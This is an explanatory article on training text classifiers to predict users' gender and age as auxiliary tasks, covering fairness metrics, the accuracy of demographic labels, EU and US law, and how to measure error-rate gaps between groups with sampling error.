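# Training models to predict users' gender and age alongside the main task: effects on fairness, leakage and stereotyping

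## What it means to train a model to predict its users' gender and age

A text classifier sorts writing into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Developers can train it to predict the writer's gender, age, or another protected attribute at the same time. Protected attributes are personal characteristics on which law or policy restricts discrimination. Developers hope the extra training will make the classifier work equally well for all groups of users.

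Suppose a social media company wants to flag offensive posts. It has 50,000 old posts that moderators have marked as offensive or inoffensive, and it knows whether a man or a woman wrote each one. Its engineers train one model to predict both labels, but the company acts only on the prediction of offensiveness. Gender is an auxiliary target here, meaning a second quantity that the model learns to predict because learning it may change how it learns the main task.

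*Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) reports experiments on about 45,000 English tweets, each labeled for hate speech and for its author's gender, race (white or non-white) and age (over 29 or not). Gender is fairly hard to predict from such text. In *Too good to be true?* (2020), van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill predicted gender from abusive language with 70% accuracy, which they considered poor compared with earlier results on other kinds of writing.

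### One encoder, several heads

The usual design has a shared encoder, which turns the post into a list of numbers (its representation), and several heads, small output layers that each make one prediction from the representation. One head outputs the probability that the post is offensive, and another the probability that a woman wrote it. BERT-base, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, has roughly 110 million adjustable weights and represents a text by 768 numbers, so a simple head with two outputs needs only about 1,500 weights. Nearly everything the model learns about language is in the shared encoder.

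Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With two tasks the engineers add two losses:

L = L_main + λ L_demographic

L_main is the loss on offensiveness and L_demographic the loss on gender. The multiplier λ is the demographic weight, which sets how strongly the demographic head influences the shared encoder. Suppose a woman wrote an offensive post, and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "offensive" and 0.6 to "woman". The main loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and the demographic loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. With λ = 0.5 the total loss is 0.48, slightly more than half of it from the gender prediction. Training then adjusts the encoder to reduce both losses. At λ = 0 the encoder learns from the main task alone. To predict age as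 well, the engineers add a third head and a third loss term with its own weight.

The published model most similar to the company's is in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth, 2024). They trained one encoder on about 45,000 posts from online communities, with heads for offensiveness and four related questions. Another head predicts whether the post is in African-American English (AAE), a dialect that researchers often use as a proxy for the writer's race. They alternated between the tasks during training instead of summing the losses. To classify new posts on a given question, they used only the head for that question.

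The company's engineers can delete the demographic head before they deploy the model, so the product has no output for gender. But the encoder keeps its trained weights, which differ from those that the main task alone would have produced. A probe, a separate classifier trained on the frozen representations, may still recover the author's gender. So a company can truthfully say that its product does not predict gender, even though the gender training still affects which posts the product flags.

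Researchers have trained models on extra outputs that are not needed at prediction time since the 1990s. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, wanted to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of death before admission to hospital. The database of 14,199 patients held 35 laboratory results, but hospitals usually obtain these only after admission, so the model could not use them as inputs for new patients. Caruana instead trained a network to predict them as extra outputs, alongside risk, from facts such as age and pulse. This network ranked patients by risk more accurately than one trained on risk alone. Caruana's explanation was that the extra tasks bias training towards representations that are useful for more than one task.

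### Five uses of the same label

An auxiliary target is only one way to use a column of gender labels, and the others work quite differently.

The company could feed the author's gender to the model as an input, next to the post. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, did this for 16,914 tweets. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.89 to 73.93, which was not statistically significant. They had inferred gender from names and profiles and could not identify it for nearly half of the tweets. Using group membership as an input can also widen the differences between groups. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, gave a sentiment classifier a separate encoder for each dialect group, and the difference between the groups in the share of cases the model caught rose from 31.0 to 65.2 points. When they also reweighted the training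 examples, it fell to 13.8. The model would also need the input for every new post, so the company would have to know or guess each author's gender.

An auxiliary target needs the label only during training, and it can help even when the same label is useless as an input. Caruana and de Sa showed this with a toy problem in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (1996). A network received two numbers, A and B, in binary code and had to learn a function of A + B from 50 examples. They also had a function of A − B, which is uncorrelated with the answer when A and B are random. Adding it as an input made almost no difference, with an error of 0.0647 against 0.0648 without it. Adding it as an output lowered the error to 0.0631, a small but significant gain, because learning A − B requires the network to decode A and B, which the main task also needs. Similarly, gender could be uncorrelated with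 whether a post is offensive and still be a useful target, provided that the features that reveal gender also help in judging offensiveness. In further experiments, noisy features did harm as inputs but not as outputs. This is encouraging for a company that has to guess its users' gender, although the noise in those experiments was random and mistakes about gender probably aren't.

The engineers may instead try to hide gender from the model. The standard technique is gradient reversal, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which used it to adapt a model from one source of data to another. A layer between the encoder and the demographic head multiplies the training signal by a negative number on its way back to the encoder. The head still learns to guess gender, while the encoder learns to make guessing harder. This is equivalent to using a negative λ for the encoder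 only. If λ were negative in the whole formula, the head would learn to give wrong answers, and the encoder could still keep the information about gender.

Labels can also be used to weight the training examples. Suppose 1,000 training posts are offensive, 800 of them by men and 200 by women. Han and colleagues' scheme gives each of the men's posts a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 800) = 0.625 and each of the women's a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 200) = 2.5, so each group has a total weight of 500. The model neither receives gender as an input nor predicts it.

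Finally, the label can enter through a fairness loss, which penalises unequal error rates. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2023) adds the term λ max(0, ε − ε_t) to the ordinary loss. Here ε is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates, and ε_t is the tolerated inequality, set to zero in these experiments. If the model wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. As before, λ is a weight, but here it multiplies a measure of inequality, and no head predicts gender. The "multi-task" in the title refers to pairs of ordinary tasks, such as predicting the sentiment and the topic of a review.

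Most work on fairness uses methods other than training the model to predict attributes such as gender as an auxiliary task. *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a software package that collects 14 methods for reducing bias. They include balancing the data, hiding the attribute and using it as an input, but none trains the encoder to predict the attribute better.

### The author and the people a post mentions

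Studies of toxic language often predict an identity that is not the author's. If a man writes that women can't drive, the author is male and the identity in the text is female. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained on 1.8 million online comments and used as auxiliary targets the groups that each comment mentions. They wanted to protect comments like "I am a black woman, how can I help?", which a classifier may flag because the same identity words turn up in so many insults. (They also tripled the weight of harmless comments that mention an identity, so the auxiliary target was not the only thing they changed.)

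Annotators can label a mentioned identity from the text itself, but an author's gender has to come from a profile, a survey or a guess. The fairness question also changes, from how often the model wrongly flags posts about women to how often it wrongly flags posts by women, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Aguirre and Dredze use both kinds of label, with one set of tweets labeled by the author's group, inferred from dialect, and one set of hateful posts labeled by the race they target. One of the heads that Spliethöver and colleagues trained combines the two by predicting whether the author belongs to the group under attack, though a model trained only on this task answered "no" for every post.

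### Error rates and fairness criteria

Suppose the company now tests its classifier on 2,000 fresh posts, with these invented results:

| | Posts by women | Posts by men |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Offensive, missed | 20 | 60 |
| Inoffensive, wrongly flagged | 90 | 35 |
| Inoffensive, left alone | 810 | 665 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the model catches. It is 80% for both women (80 out of 100) and men (240 out of 300). The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that the model wrongly flags. It is 10% for women (90 out of 900) and 5% for men (35 out of 700). A group gap is the difference between two groups in one such rate, so the gap here is zero for true positives and five points for false positives. The problem would not have shown up in accuracy, which is 89% for women and 90.5% for men.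 Real gaps can be much larger. The simplest model that Spliethöver and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 37.2% of the inoffensive posts in AAE and 19.0% of the other inoffensive posts.

Equalized odds requires the true positive and false positive rates to be the same in every group, so this classifier fails. It would pass the weaker test that Han and colleagues use, which compares only true positive rates. They are concerned with decisions where a positive answer is a benefit, such as a job or a loan. In moderation, a positive answer means taking a post down, and the users harmed most are those whose posts are wrongly removed.

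Demographic parity requires the model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group, whatever the true labels are. The company's model flags 17% of women's posts and 27.5% of men's. If the engineers lowered women's false positive rate to 5%, they would achieve equalized odds, but the model would flag only 12.5% of women's posts and be further from parity. To reach parity by flagging 275 posts by women, it would have to flag at least 175 inoffensive ones, because women wrote only 100 offensive posts. Aguirre and Dredze chose equalized odds for this sort of reason: demographic parity causes problems when the true labels correlate with the group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound on the resulting errors in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*. Under demographic parity, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference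 between their shares of real positives, which for the company are the offensive posts. Those shares are 30% for men and 10% for women, so even an otherwise perfect classifier would have error rates that add up to 20 percentage points.

### Two opposed expectations

The case for adding the gender target rests on differences in how groups write. Spliethöver and colleagues give the sentence "We was at some random-ass bar", which may be unremarkable between speakers of AAE but which a model trained mostly on standard English may classify as lewd. To predict the dialect, the encoder has to learn the grammar and vocabulary that mark it. The main head can then use those features to interpret "random-ass" in its ordinary sense, so fewer posts by AAE speakers should be wrongly flagged. Benton, Mitchell and Hovy (2017) argued similarly for gender in *Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health using Social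 Media Text*. Patterns of mental illness differ between men and women, so a gender target "may help to sharpen the model". Their scores mostly improved, though not significantly for most conditions, and they measured accuracy over all users, not the gap between men and women.

The argument against a gender head starts from the same features and holds that the head gives the model a cleaner signal to discriminate by. In the table, men's posts are offensive three times as often as women's. A post might contain wording that is three times as common in offensive posts as in inoffensive ones, whoever writes it. A model with no information about gender starts from the overall share of 20% and arrives at a probability of 43%, so at a threshold of 50% the post stays up. A model that can tell gender from style starts from 30% for a man and 10% for a woman and arrives at 56% and 25%, so it removes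 the post only if the style looks like a man's. Training favours these probabilities because they are correct on average, but they lead the model to remove harmless posts by men. Relying on gender in this way is a shortcut if it worsens fairness without a worthwhile gain in performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, a study of medical images, offers a way to test for this, based on the idea that if a model takes shortcuts, making it encode the attribute more or less strongly should consistently change its fairness.

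Under both accounts, the encoder can carry information about gender. The accounts differ on whether the main head uses it to interpret particular words differently or to move a whole group's scores up or down. The combined loss rewards either use if it improves the predictions. Parikh and colleagues, who worked with tabular data and chest X-rays, accept part of each account. They call demographic shortcuts a genuine threat but hold that some encoding is necessary when the attribute correlates with the true label.

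In the dialect experiment closest to the company's case, Spliethöver and colleagues got mixed results from adding the dialect head. When they added it to a model that learned only offensiveness, the share of inoffensive AAE posts that the model wrongly flagged fell from 37.2% to 35.4%. When they added it to a model that was already learning all five questions, the share rose from 33.1% to 35.3%.

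## Obtaining gender and age labels: accuracy, consent and law

The social media company in the example knew whether a man or a woman had written each of its 50,000 posts. Most developers don't know this, so they have to ask their users, look at profiles, or guess from names, photos or posts.

### Asking users or looking at their profiles

Asking users is the most direct method. The company can explain why it wants the answer, users can decline, and the question can offer more than two genders. But people who answer may write differently from people who decline, and people who wrote old posts may have left the site. One compromise is to ask only the people who wrote the test posts, where wrong labels distort the measured gap between groups, and to train on labels that are easier to get.

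Gender and age labels are easy to obtain from profile fields, which users have already filled in for another purpose. Someone below a site's minimum age has a reason to enter a false date of birth. A user who gives their real date of birth to open an account does not, by doing so, agree to its use in training a classifier.

Names say little about age and often, as Waseem and Hovy found, not enough about gender.

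Gender and age can both be estimated from profile photos. Huang and Paul (2019), in *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification*, collected tweets about flu vaccination, Amazon music reviews, and Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants. They used Microsoft's face-recognition service to estimate users' gender and age from their profile photos, then used the estimates to train a classifier that adapts to different groups of users. To check the estimates, two annotators guessed the gender and age of 100 sampled users from the same photos, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators' final labels matched the service's for 88% of users on gender but only 68% on age, even though there were just two age groups, "30 or under" and "over 30".

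With two groups of equal size, unrelated labels would match half the time, so 68% agreement on age is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone is about 6 points either way for gender and 9 for age. Both percentages may overstate the accuracy, because the annotators saw the same photos as the service. If a user had posted a ten-year-old picture, both would tend to guess too young. Huang and Paul did not compare the labels with users' own answers.

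Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, got better agreement from another commercial service, Face++. They took 50 users for each of five languages and asked three crowdworkers to label each photo. Face++ matched the majority vote on gender for 94.4% of users and on binary age for 82.8%, though the age figure for Spanish was 76%. They call this a rough estimate and say their annotations are not ground truth.

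Labelling users from their photos also leaves out everyone without a usable photo. Women made up 57.5% of Huang and Paul's Twitter data, a much larger share than surveys find among Twitter users. They suggest that people who post photos may be an unusual group. They used only public profiles and deleted the photos afterwards, but planned to share the estimates with other researchers. People who make a photo public have not necessarily agreed to have those estimates shared.

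### What two categories leave out

Both teams sorted everyone into two genders and two age groups. A photo service that labels people only as "male" or "female" will put nonbinary people in one group or the other. Their posts then count towards that group's error rates, and the company cannot tell whether its classifier works badly for them.

A binary age label that splits users at 30 puts a 31-year-old in the same group as an 80-year-old. If few of the users over 30 are also over 70, the measured gap between the two groups may be close to zero even when a classifier often wrongly flags posts by people over 70. The boundary can also differ between datasets. Huang and colleagues split the users in each language at the median age, which was 26 for Portuguese and 43 for Italian. A 40-year-old is therefore in the older group in Portuguese and the younger group in Italian, so a gap between "old"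 and "young" doesn't mean the same thing in the two languages.

### Guessing from the text itself

A developer can also guess gender or age from the posts, without any profile, but a single post is weak evidence. Huang and Paul trained a simple classifier to predict their photo labels from one document at a time. On balanced data, where chance gives 50%, it got gender right for about 60% of tweets and 69% of restaurant reviews, and age right for 61% to 65% of documents, depending on the dataset. A stronger model with many posts per author should do better, but the method would still be circular, because the labels would come from the same text that the main classifier uses.

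The circularity can create a gap that doesn't exist. Take 1,000 inoffensive posts by men and 1,000 by women, and suppose that 200 in each group contain swearing. The classifier wrongly flags half of the posts with swearing and none of the others, so its false positive rate is 10% for both men and women. Now suppose the company doesn't know who wrote the posts and uses a guesser that labels every post with swearing as a man's and every other post as a woman's. The "men" have 400 posts, of which the classifier flags 200, and the "women" have 1,600, of which it flags none. The company would measure a gap of 50 points when the true gap is zero. With a different guesser, it could also miss a real gap, for instance if the classifier wrongly flags only posts by women who swear and the guesser counts those women as men.

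Training has a similar problem. The demographic head learns to copy the guesser, so the encoder learns which kinds of writing the guesser labels as women's. It learns nothing from the women the guesser labeled as men, and the main classifier may be least accurate for these users.

In Huang and colleagues' hate-speech data, which had race labels from photos, the n-word was more strongly associated with white authors than with others. Earlier work that inferred race from the text found the opposite. Huang and colleagues see this as a reason to get labels from a source independent of the posts. The contrast doesn't prove that the earlier labels were wrong, since the photo service matched annotators on race for only 90% of English users. But a company that used African American English as a proxy for race would have no way to notice such a reversal.

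Statisticians still develop methods that guess the attribute from the model's inputs. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, work with tabular data, not text. They assume that some predictors are distributed differently in each group, and use those predictors to sort people into clusters, which they treat as the protected groups. They derive bounds on how often this recovers the true group, which hold if the assumption does. For classification, they try each candidate predictor in turn and compare the average outcomes of the resulting clusters. Users may then choose the clusters with the smallest difference, so a company without true labels could end up choosing whichever definition of the groups made its data look fairest.

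### How wrong labels shrink a measured gap

Photo labels are less circular than text labels, but they contain mistakes, and even random mistakes distort the measured gap. Suppose two groups have each written 1,000 inoffensive posts, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of group A's and 10% of group B's, so the true gap in the false positive rate is 20 points. If 15% of the posts in each group, chosen at random, get the other group's label, the posts labeled A are 850 from A, of which the classifier flags 255, and 150 from B, of which it flags 15. That makes 270 out of 1,000, or 27%. The posts labeled B are 850 from B, with 85 flagged, and 150 from A, with 45 flagged, which makes 13%. The measured gap is therefore 14 points instead of 20.

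With equal groups and a share e of labels swapped in each, the rule is:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

At e = 0.15 the multiplier is 0.7, and at e = 0.5 the labels are useless and the measured gap is zero. If the company knows e, it can divide the measured gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap, 14 / 0.7 = 20. The table applies this rule to the photo labels, on the generous assumption that the annotators were always right.

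| Labels | Match with annotators | A true gap of 20 points looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, Huang and colleagues | 94.4% | 17.8 |
| Gender, Huang and Paul | 88% | 15.2 |
| Binary age, Huang and colleagues | 82.8% | 13.1 |
| Binary age, Huang and Paul | 68% | 7.2 |

Huang and Paul say that inaccurate demographic labels don't affect the evaluation of their classifier, because they don't use those labels at test time. That is right for overall accuracy, which they measured, but a company that wants to compare results across groups needs the labels at test time.

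Label errors shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. Suppose group A wrote only 100 of 1,000 inoffensive posts, and 15% of labels are again swapped. Then 85 of A's posts keep their label, while 135 of B's posts are now labeled A. Most of the posts labeled A were therefore written by group B, and the 20-point gap appears to be about 7 points.

Label errors also make improvements harder to detect. If 15% of labels are wrong and a demographic head reduces the true gap from 20 points to 16, the measured gap falls only from 14 to 11.2, while the sampling error stays about the same. The company would need roughly twice as many test posts to detect this change as it would with error-free labels. With the age labels, which are 68% accurate, it would need nearly eight times as many.

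All this assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's behaviour. If they are related, as in the swearing example, the measured gap can be too large or too small, and dividing by the multiplier won't fix it.

### European law

In the EU, race labels are harder to use lawfully than gender or age labels. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories: race and ethnicity, politics, religion and philosophical belief, union membership, health, genetics, sex life and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Gender and age are not on the list, but they are still personal data, so a company needs an ordinary legal basis for using them and can't freely reuse data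 it collected for another purpose. A dialect label that stands in for the writer's race probably counts as special-category data, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" racial origin.

The EU AI Act has its own exception for correcting bias, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened. The old exception, in Article 10(5), covered only companies that develop "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 4a, which replaced it on 27 July 2026, also covers companies that use high-risk systems and companies that develop or use other AI systems and models. A moderation classifier outside the high-risk category can therefore qualify if its biases are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

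The company may use the labels only if it can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must secure the labels, control access to them and give no other party access, so having an outside photo service estimate users' race is risky. It must delete the labels once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why using them was strictly necessary. Article 4a doesn't oblige companies in the wider group to look for bias.

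Measuring a gap by race fits this exception most easily. Training a race head to reduce the gap could count as correction, but the company would have to explain why that was strictly necessary, which is difficult if the head doesn't reliably reduce the gap. Giving the model the author's race for every new post fits badly, since the company would need to keep collecting labels that it is supposed to delete. These conditions don't apply to gender and age labels, although EU equal-treatment law separately restricts the use of sex in decisions such as hiring.

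### American law

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 9. Its anti-discrimination laws instead restrict what employers and lenders do with protected attributes, so they would matter for the company's classifier if, for example, an employer used it to screen applicants' posts. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by sex. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over, so labels that split people at 30 are a poor guide to compliance with it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, marital status and age, among other factors, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises.

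The clearest violation is disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer uses an applicant's sex as an input to a hiring model. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by sex, so an employer can't close a gap by giving women a lower threshold. Credit law is more permissive about age and lets a statistically sound scoring system take it into account, provided that being 62 or over doesn't count against an applicant.

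Disparate impact, by contrast, occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds, which may exclude many women and is legal only if the business needs it. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The doctrine is the main legal reason for an American employer to care about gaps between groups in the results of a model that never receives anyone's sex.

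The Trump administration has been dismantling federal enforcement of the disparate-impact doctrine. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such claims low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces them, interprets and applies them. The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). In October the White House was reviewing the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its guidelines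 on employee selection. The federal agenda had projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. For automated credit models, this means the federal government would act only on proven, intentional discrimination, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Fair-housing and fair-lending organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. Disparate-impact claims can still be brought under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

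Measures that favour a protected group have also become riskier. On 29 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

Neither Title VII nor ECOA mentions training a model on sex labels and then deleting the demographic head. An employer could argue that the finished model never receives an applicant's sex and gives identical texts identical scores. An opponent could reply that the employer deliberately taught the model to recognise women's writing, which the model now uses as a proxy for sex. It's unclear which argument a court would accept, but the narrowing of disparate-impact liability has not weakened the second. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus their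 compliance work on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination. Adding a demographic head is a deliberate design choice, unlike an unnoticed gap between groups.

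## Measuring error rates by demographic group in a text classifier

Once the company has gender and age labels for its test posts, it can check whether its classifier makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The classifier may be a large language model that the company didn't train, which sorts posts by following a written instruction. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find gaps between groups in such models, though the gaps range from none to very large depending on the task, the model and the group.

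### Gaps in current language models

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test set for hate-speech detectors. They filled the blank in each template with seven groups in turn, including women, Muslims and immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and non-hateful sentences classified correctly) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The gaps for the other two models were 1.6 points or less.

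Differences in wording can't explain these gaps, because only the name of the group changed. The models also had to give a reason for each answer. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed the sentence about women, its reason was that the sentence expressed personal dislike or attacked one individual, whereas for the same sentence about another group its reason was the group's protected status. Wang and Song then added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap did not close. They grouped sentences by whom they attack, so a company can't use the result to judge how its classifier treats posts written by women.

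Results grouped by author are more mixed. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini and Latimer-4o-mini missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in AAE as in general American English. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) tested eight language models on scoring essays and found that their errors hardly differed by the author's age or race. The exceptions were OLMo 2 and, on two kinds of essay, differences of up to 5%.

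*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that scoring errors differed significantly by gender in only one essay set, but by the writer's first language in five. Non-native writers fared worse than native writers when the model had guessed their language background correctly, but not when it had guessed wrongly. This seems to count against the idea that recognising users will help them, but it may only mean that the least native-sounding essays were both the easiest to recognise and the hardest to score.

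Several studies test how well a model can identify a person's occupation from a biography. The standard dataset, from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), contains 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations, with gender taken from the pronouns. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 named the right occupation for 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. The overall gap in the true positive rate was 6 points, but the root-mean-square gap across occupations was 28.5 points, so large gaps in opposite directions had mostly cancelled out. The test used a reduced version of the data, and small numbers of biographies per occupation would inflate the root-mean-square gap. The direction of these gaps follows stereotypes. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) put different first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation,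 and Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors more often when the biographies had men's names and dietitians more often when they had women's names.

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini with a smaller classifier on transcripts of clinical interviews. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected depression in 74% of depressed men and 81% of depressed women. The smaller classifier, which had 110 million weights and was trained on the same interviews, detected it in 39% and 53%. The smaller classifier was about 270 times as fast, which is one reason companies still train small classifiers.

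Since a gap on one task says so little about the gap on another, the company has to measure its own.

### Choosing the error that does harm

The company should decide which error hurts people before it looks at any results. In moderation this is usually the false positive. In depression screening it is more often the false negative, where a person who needs help doesn't get it, and in recruitment it is missing a qualified candidate. If the company chooses after computing several rates for several groups, it will probably find one that looks fine.

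Junias and colleagues' results show how much depends on this choice. GPT-4o-mini got 0.93 out of 1 on their fairness score, which is 1 minus the difference between men's and women's true positive rates. But its balanced accuracy was 0.69 for men and 0.79 for women, which implies that it misclassified about 36% of non-depressed men and 23% of non-depressed women as depressed. The fairness score doesn't measure this 13-point gap in false positive rates, which would matter to someone who might lose a job over a false diagnosis.

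A classifier can be more accurate on one group's text and still flag that group's harmless text more often. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. It was more accurate on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English (94.3% against 87.5%), but it mislabeled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. This is possible because the crowdworkers had labeled few of the AAE tweets harmless, at most one in eight judging from these figures. A classifier that called nearly everything in AAE offensive would therefore usually agree with them.

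### Groups and combinations of groups

The next step is to compute the chosen rate for each group and then for each combination, such as women over 60. Averages over a whole group can hide most of a problem. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same symptoms for patients of different ages and genders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended emergency care for 96.7% of the 25-year-old men and 6.7% of the 25-year-old women, but at ages 38 and 65 it recommended it for everyone. Averaged over the three ages, the gap is 30 points, which is wrong for every age. (These are referral rates, and a difference is an error only if young men and women with these symptoms need the same care.)

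The worst-off combination can also change with the data. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, trained simple classifiers to detect depression from people's tweets. They used two datasets, one with 475 depressed users and the other with 1,400, each with as many controls. The larger one is the data on which Benton and colleagues tried a gender target. Because there were so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users, Aguirre and colleagues combined them into one category, people of colour. These are some of the average F1 scores:

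| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Women of colour had by far the worst score in the smaller dataset and the best in the larger one, so a conclusion drawn from either dataset would have been wrong for the other. The labels are a weakness because Aguirre and colleagues inferred gender and race from the tweets themselves, but labels based on names gave similar results for the users they covered.

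Finer combinations of demographic groups contain fewer people. *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (2025) found stable results for people aged 18 to 25 but volatile ones for the over-60s, where a few errors could change accuracy drastically. The company should list every combination it cares about, with the number of cases in each, and state which are too small to judge.

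### Sampling error

Suppose the test data contain 100 offensive posts by group A and 100 by group B, and the classifier catches 80 of A's and 72 of B's. The gap in the true positive rate is 0.08. A different sample of posts would give a different gap, and the standard error (SE) measures how much it would typically vary:

SE = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 0.060

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.12, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from −0.04 to 0.20. The data are compatible with a gap of 20 points, no gap, or a small gap in favour of group B.

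The same formula applies to the company's earlier test on 2,000 posts. The 5-point gap in the false positive rate has an interval of about 2.5 points either way, so the company can be fairly confident that it wrongly flags a larger share of women's inoffensive posts. The gap in the true positive rate was zero, but its interval is 9 points either way because women wrote only 100 of the offensive posts, so the test does not show that the classifier catches offensive posts equally well in both groups.

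How many cases would settle the matter? If the rates stayed at 0.80 and 0.72, the interval would exclude zero from 218 cases per group. But when the true gap is 0.08, about half of all samples show a smaller one, so a company with 218 cases per group would miss the gap about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of cases per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.08² ≈ 440

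The table gives the same calculation for other gaps, with the better-off group always at 0.80. The last column applies when 10% of women's posts are offensive and moderators therefore have to read an average of ten to find one offensive post.

| True gap | Offensive posts needed per group | Posts by women to label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | 800 |
| 8 points | 440 | 4,400 |
| 4 points | 1,700 | 17,000 |
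| 2 points | 6,500 | 65,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. False positive rates are cheaper to measure in moderation, because most posts are inoffensive.

The formula assumes that posts are independent, but posts by the same person aren't. A simple remedy is the bootstrap, in which the company draws authors at random from its test data, with replacement, until it has as many as the data contains. It then recomputes the gap from those authors' posts. After at least a thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two classifiers, the company should apply both to each resample and record the difference between their gaps, because some of the sampling noise then cancels out.

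Huang and colleagues compared the error rates of hate-speech classifiers in five languages by the age, gender, race and country of the text's author. For each trait, they added up each group's distance from the overall error rate. With only two groups, this sum equals the gap between their error rates, since the overall rate lies between the two, but it doesn't show which group does worse. Their best English classifier, a recurrent neural network with an accuracy of 89.8%, had gaps in the false positive rate of 11.8 points by age, 6.3 by race, 6.1 by country and 5.5 by gender. The English test data had roughly 12,500 tweets, so sampling error is only one or two points either way, too small to explain these gaps.

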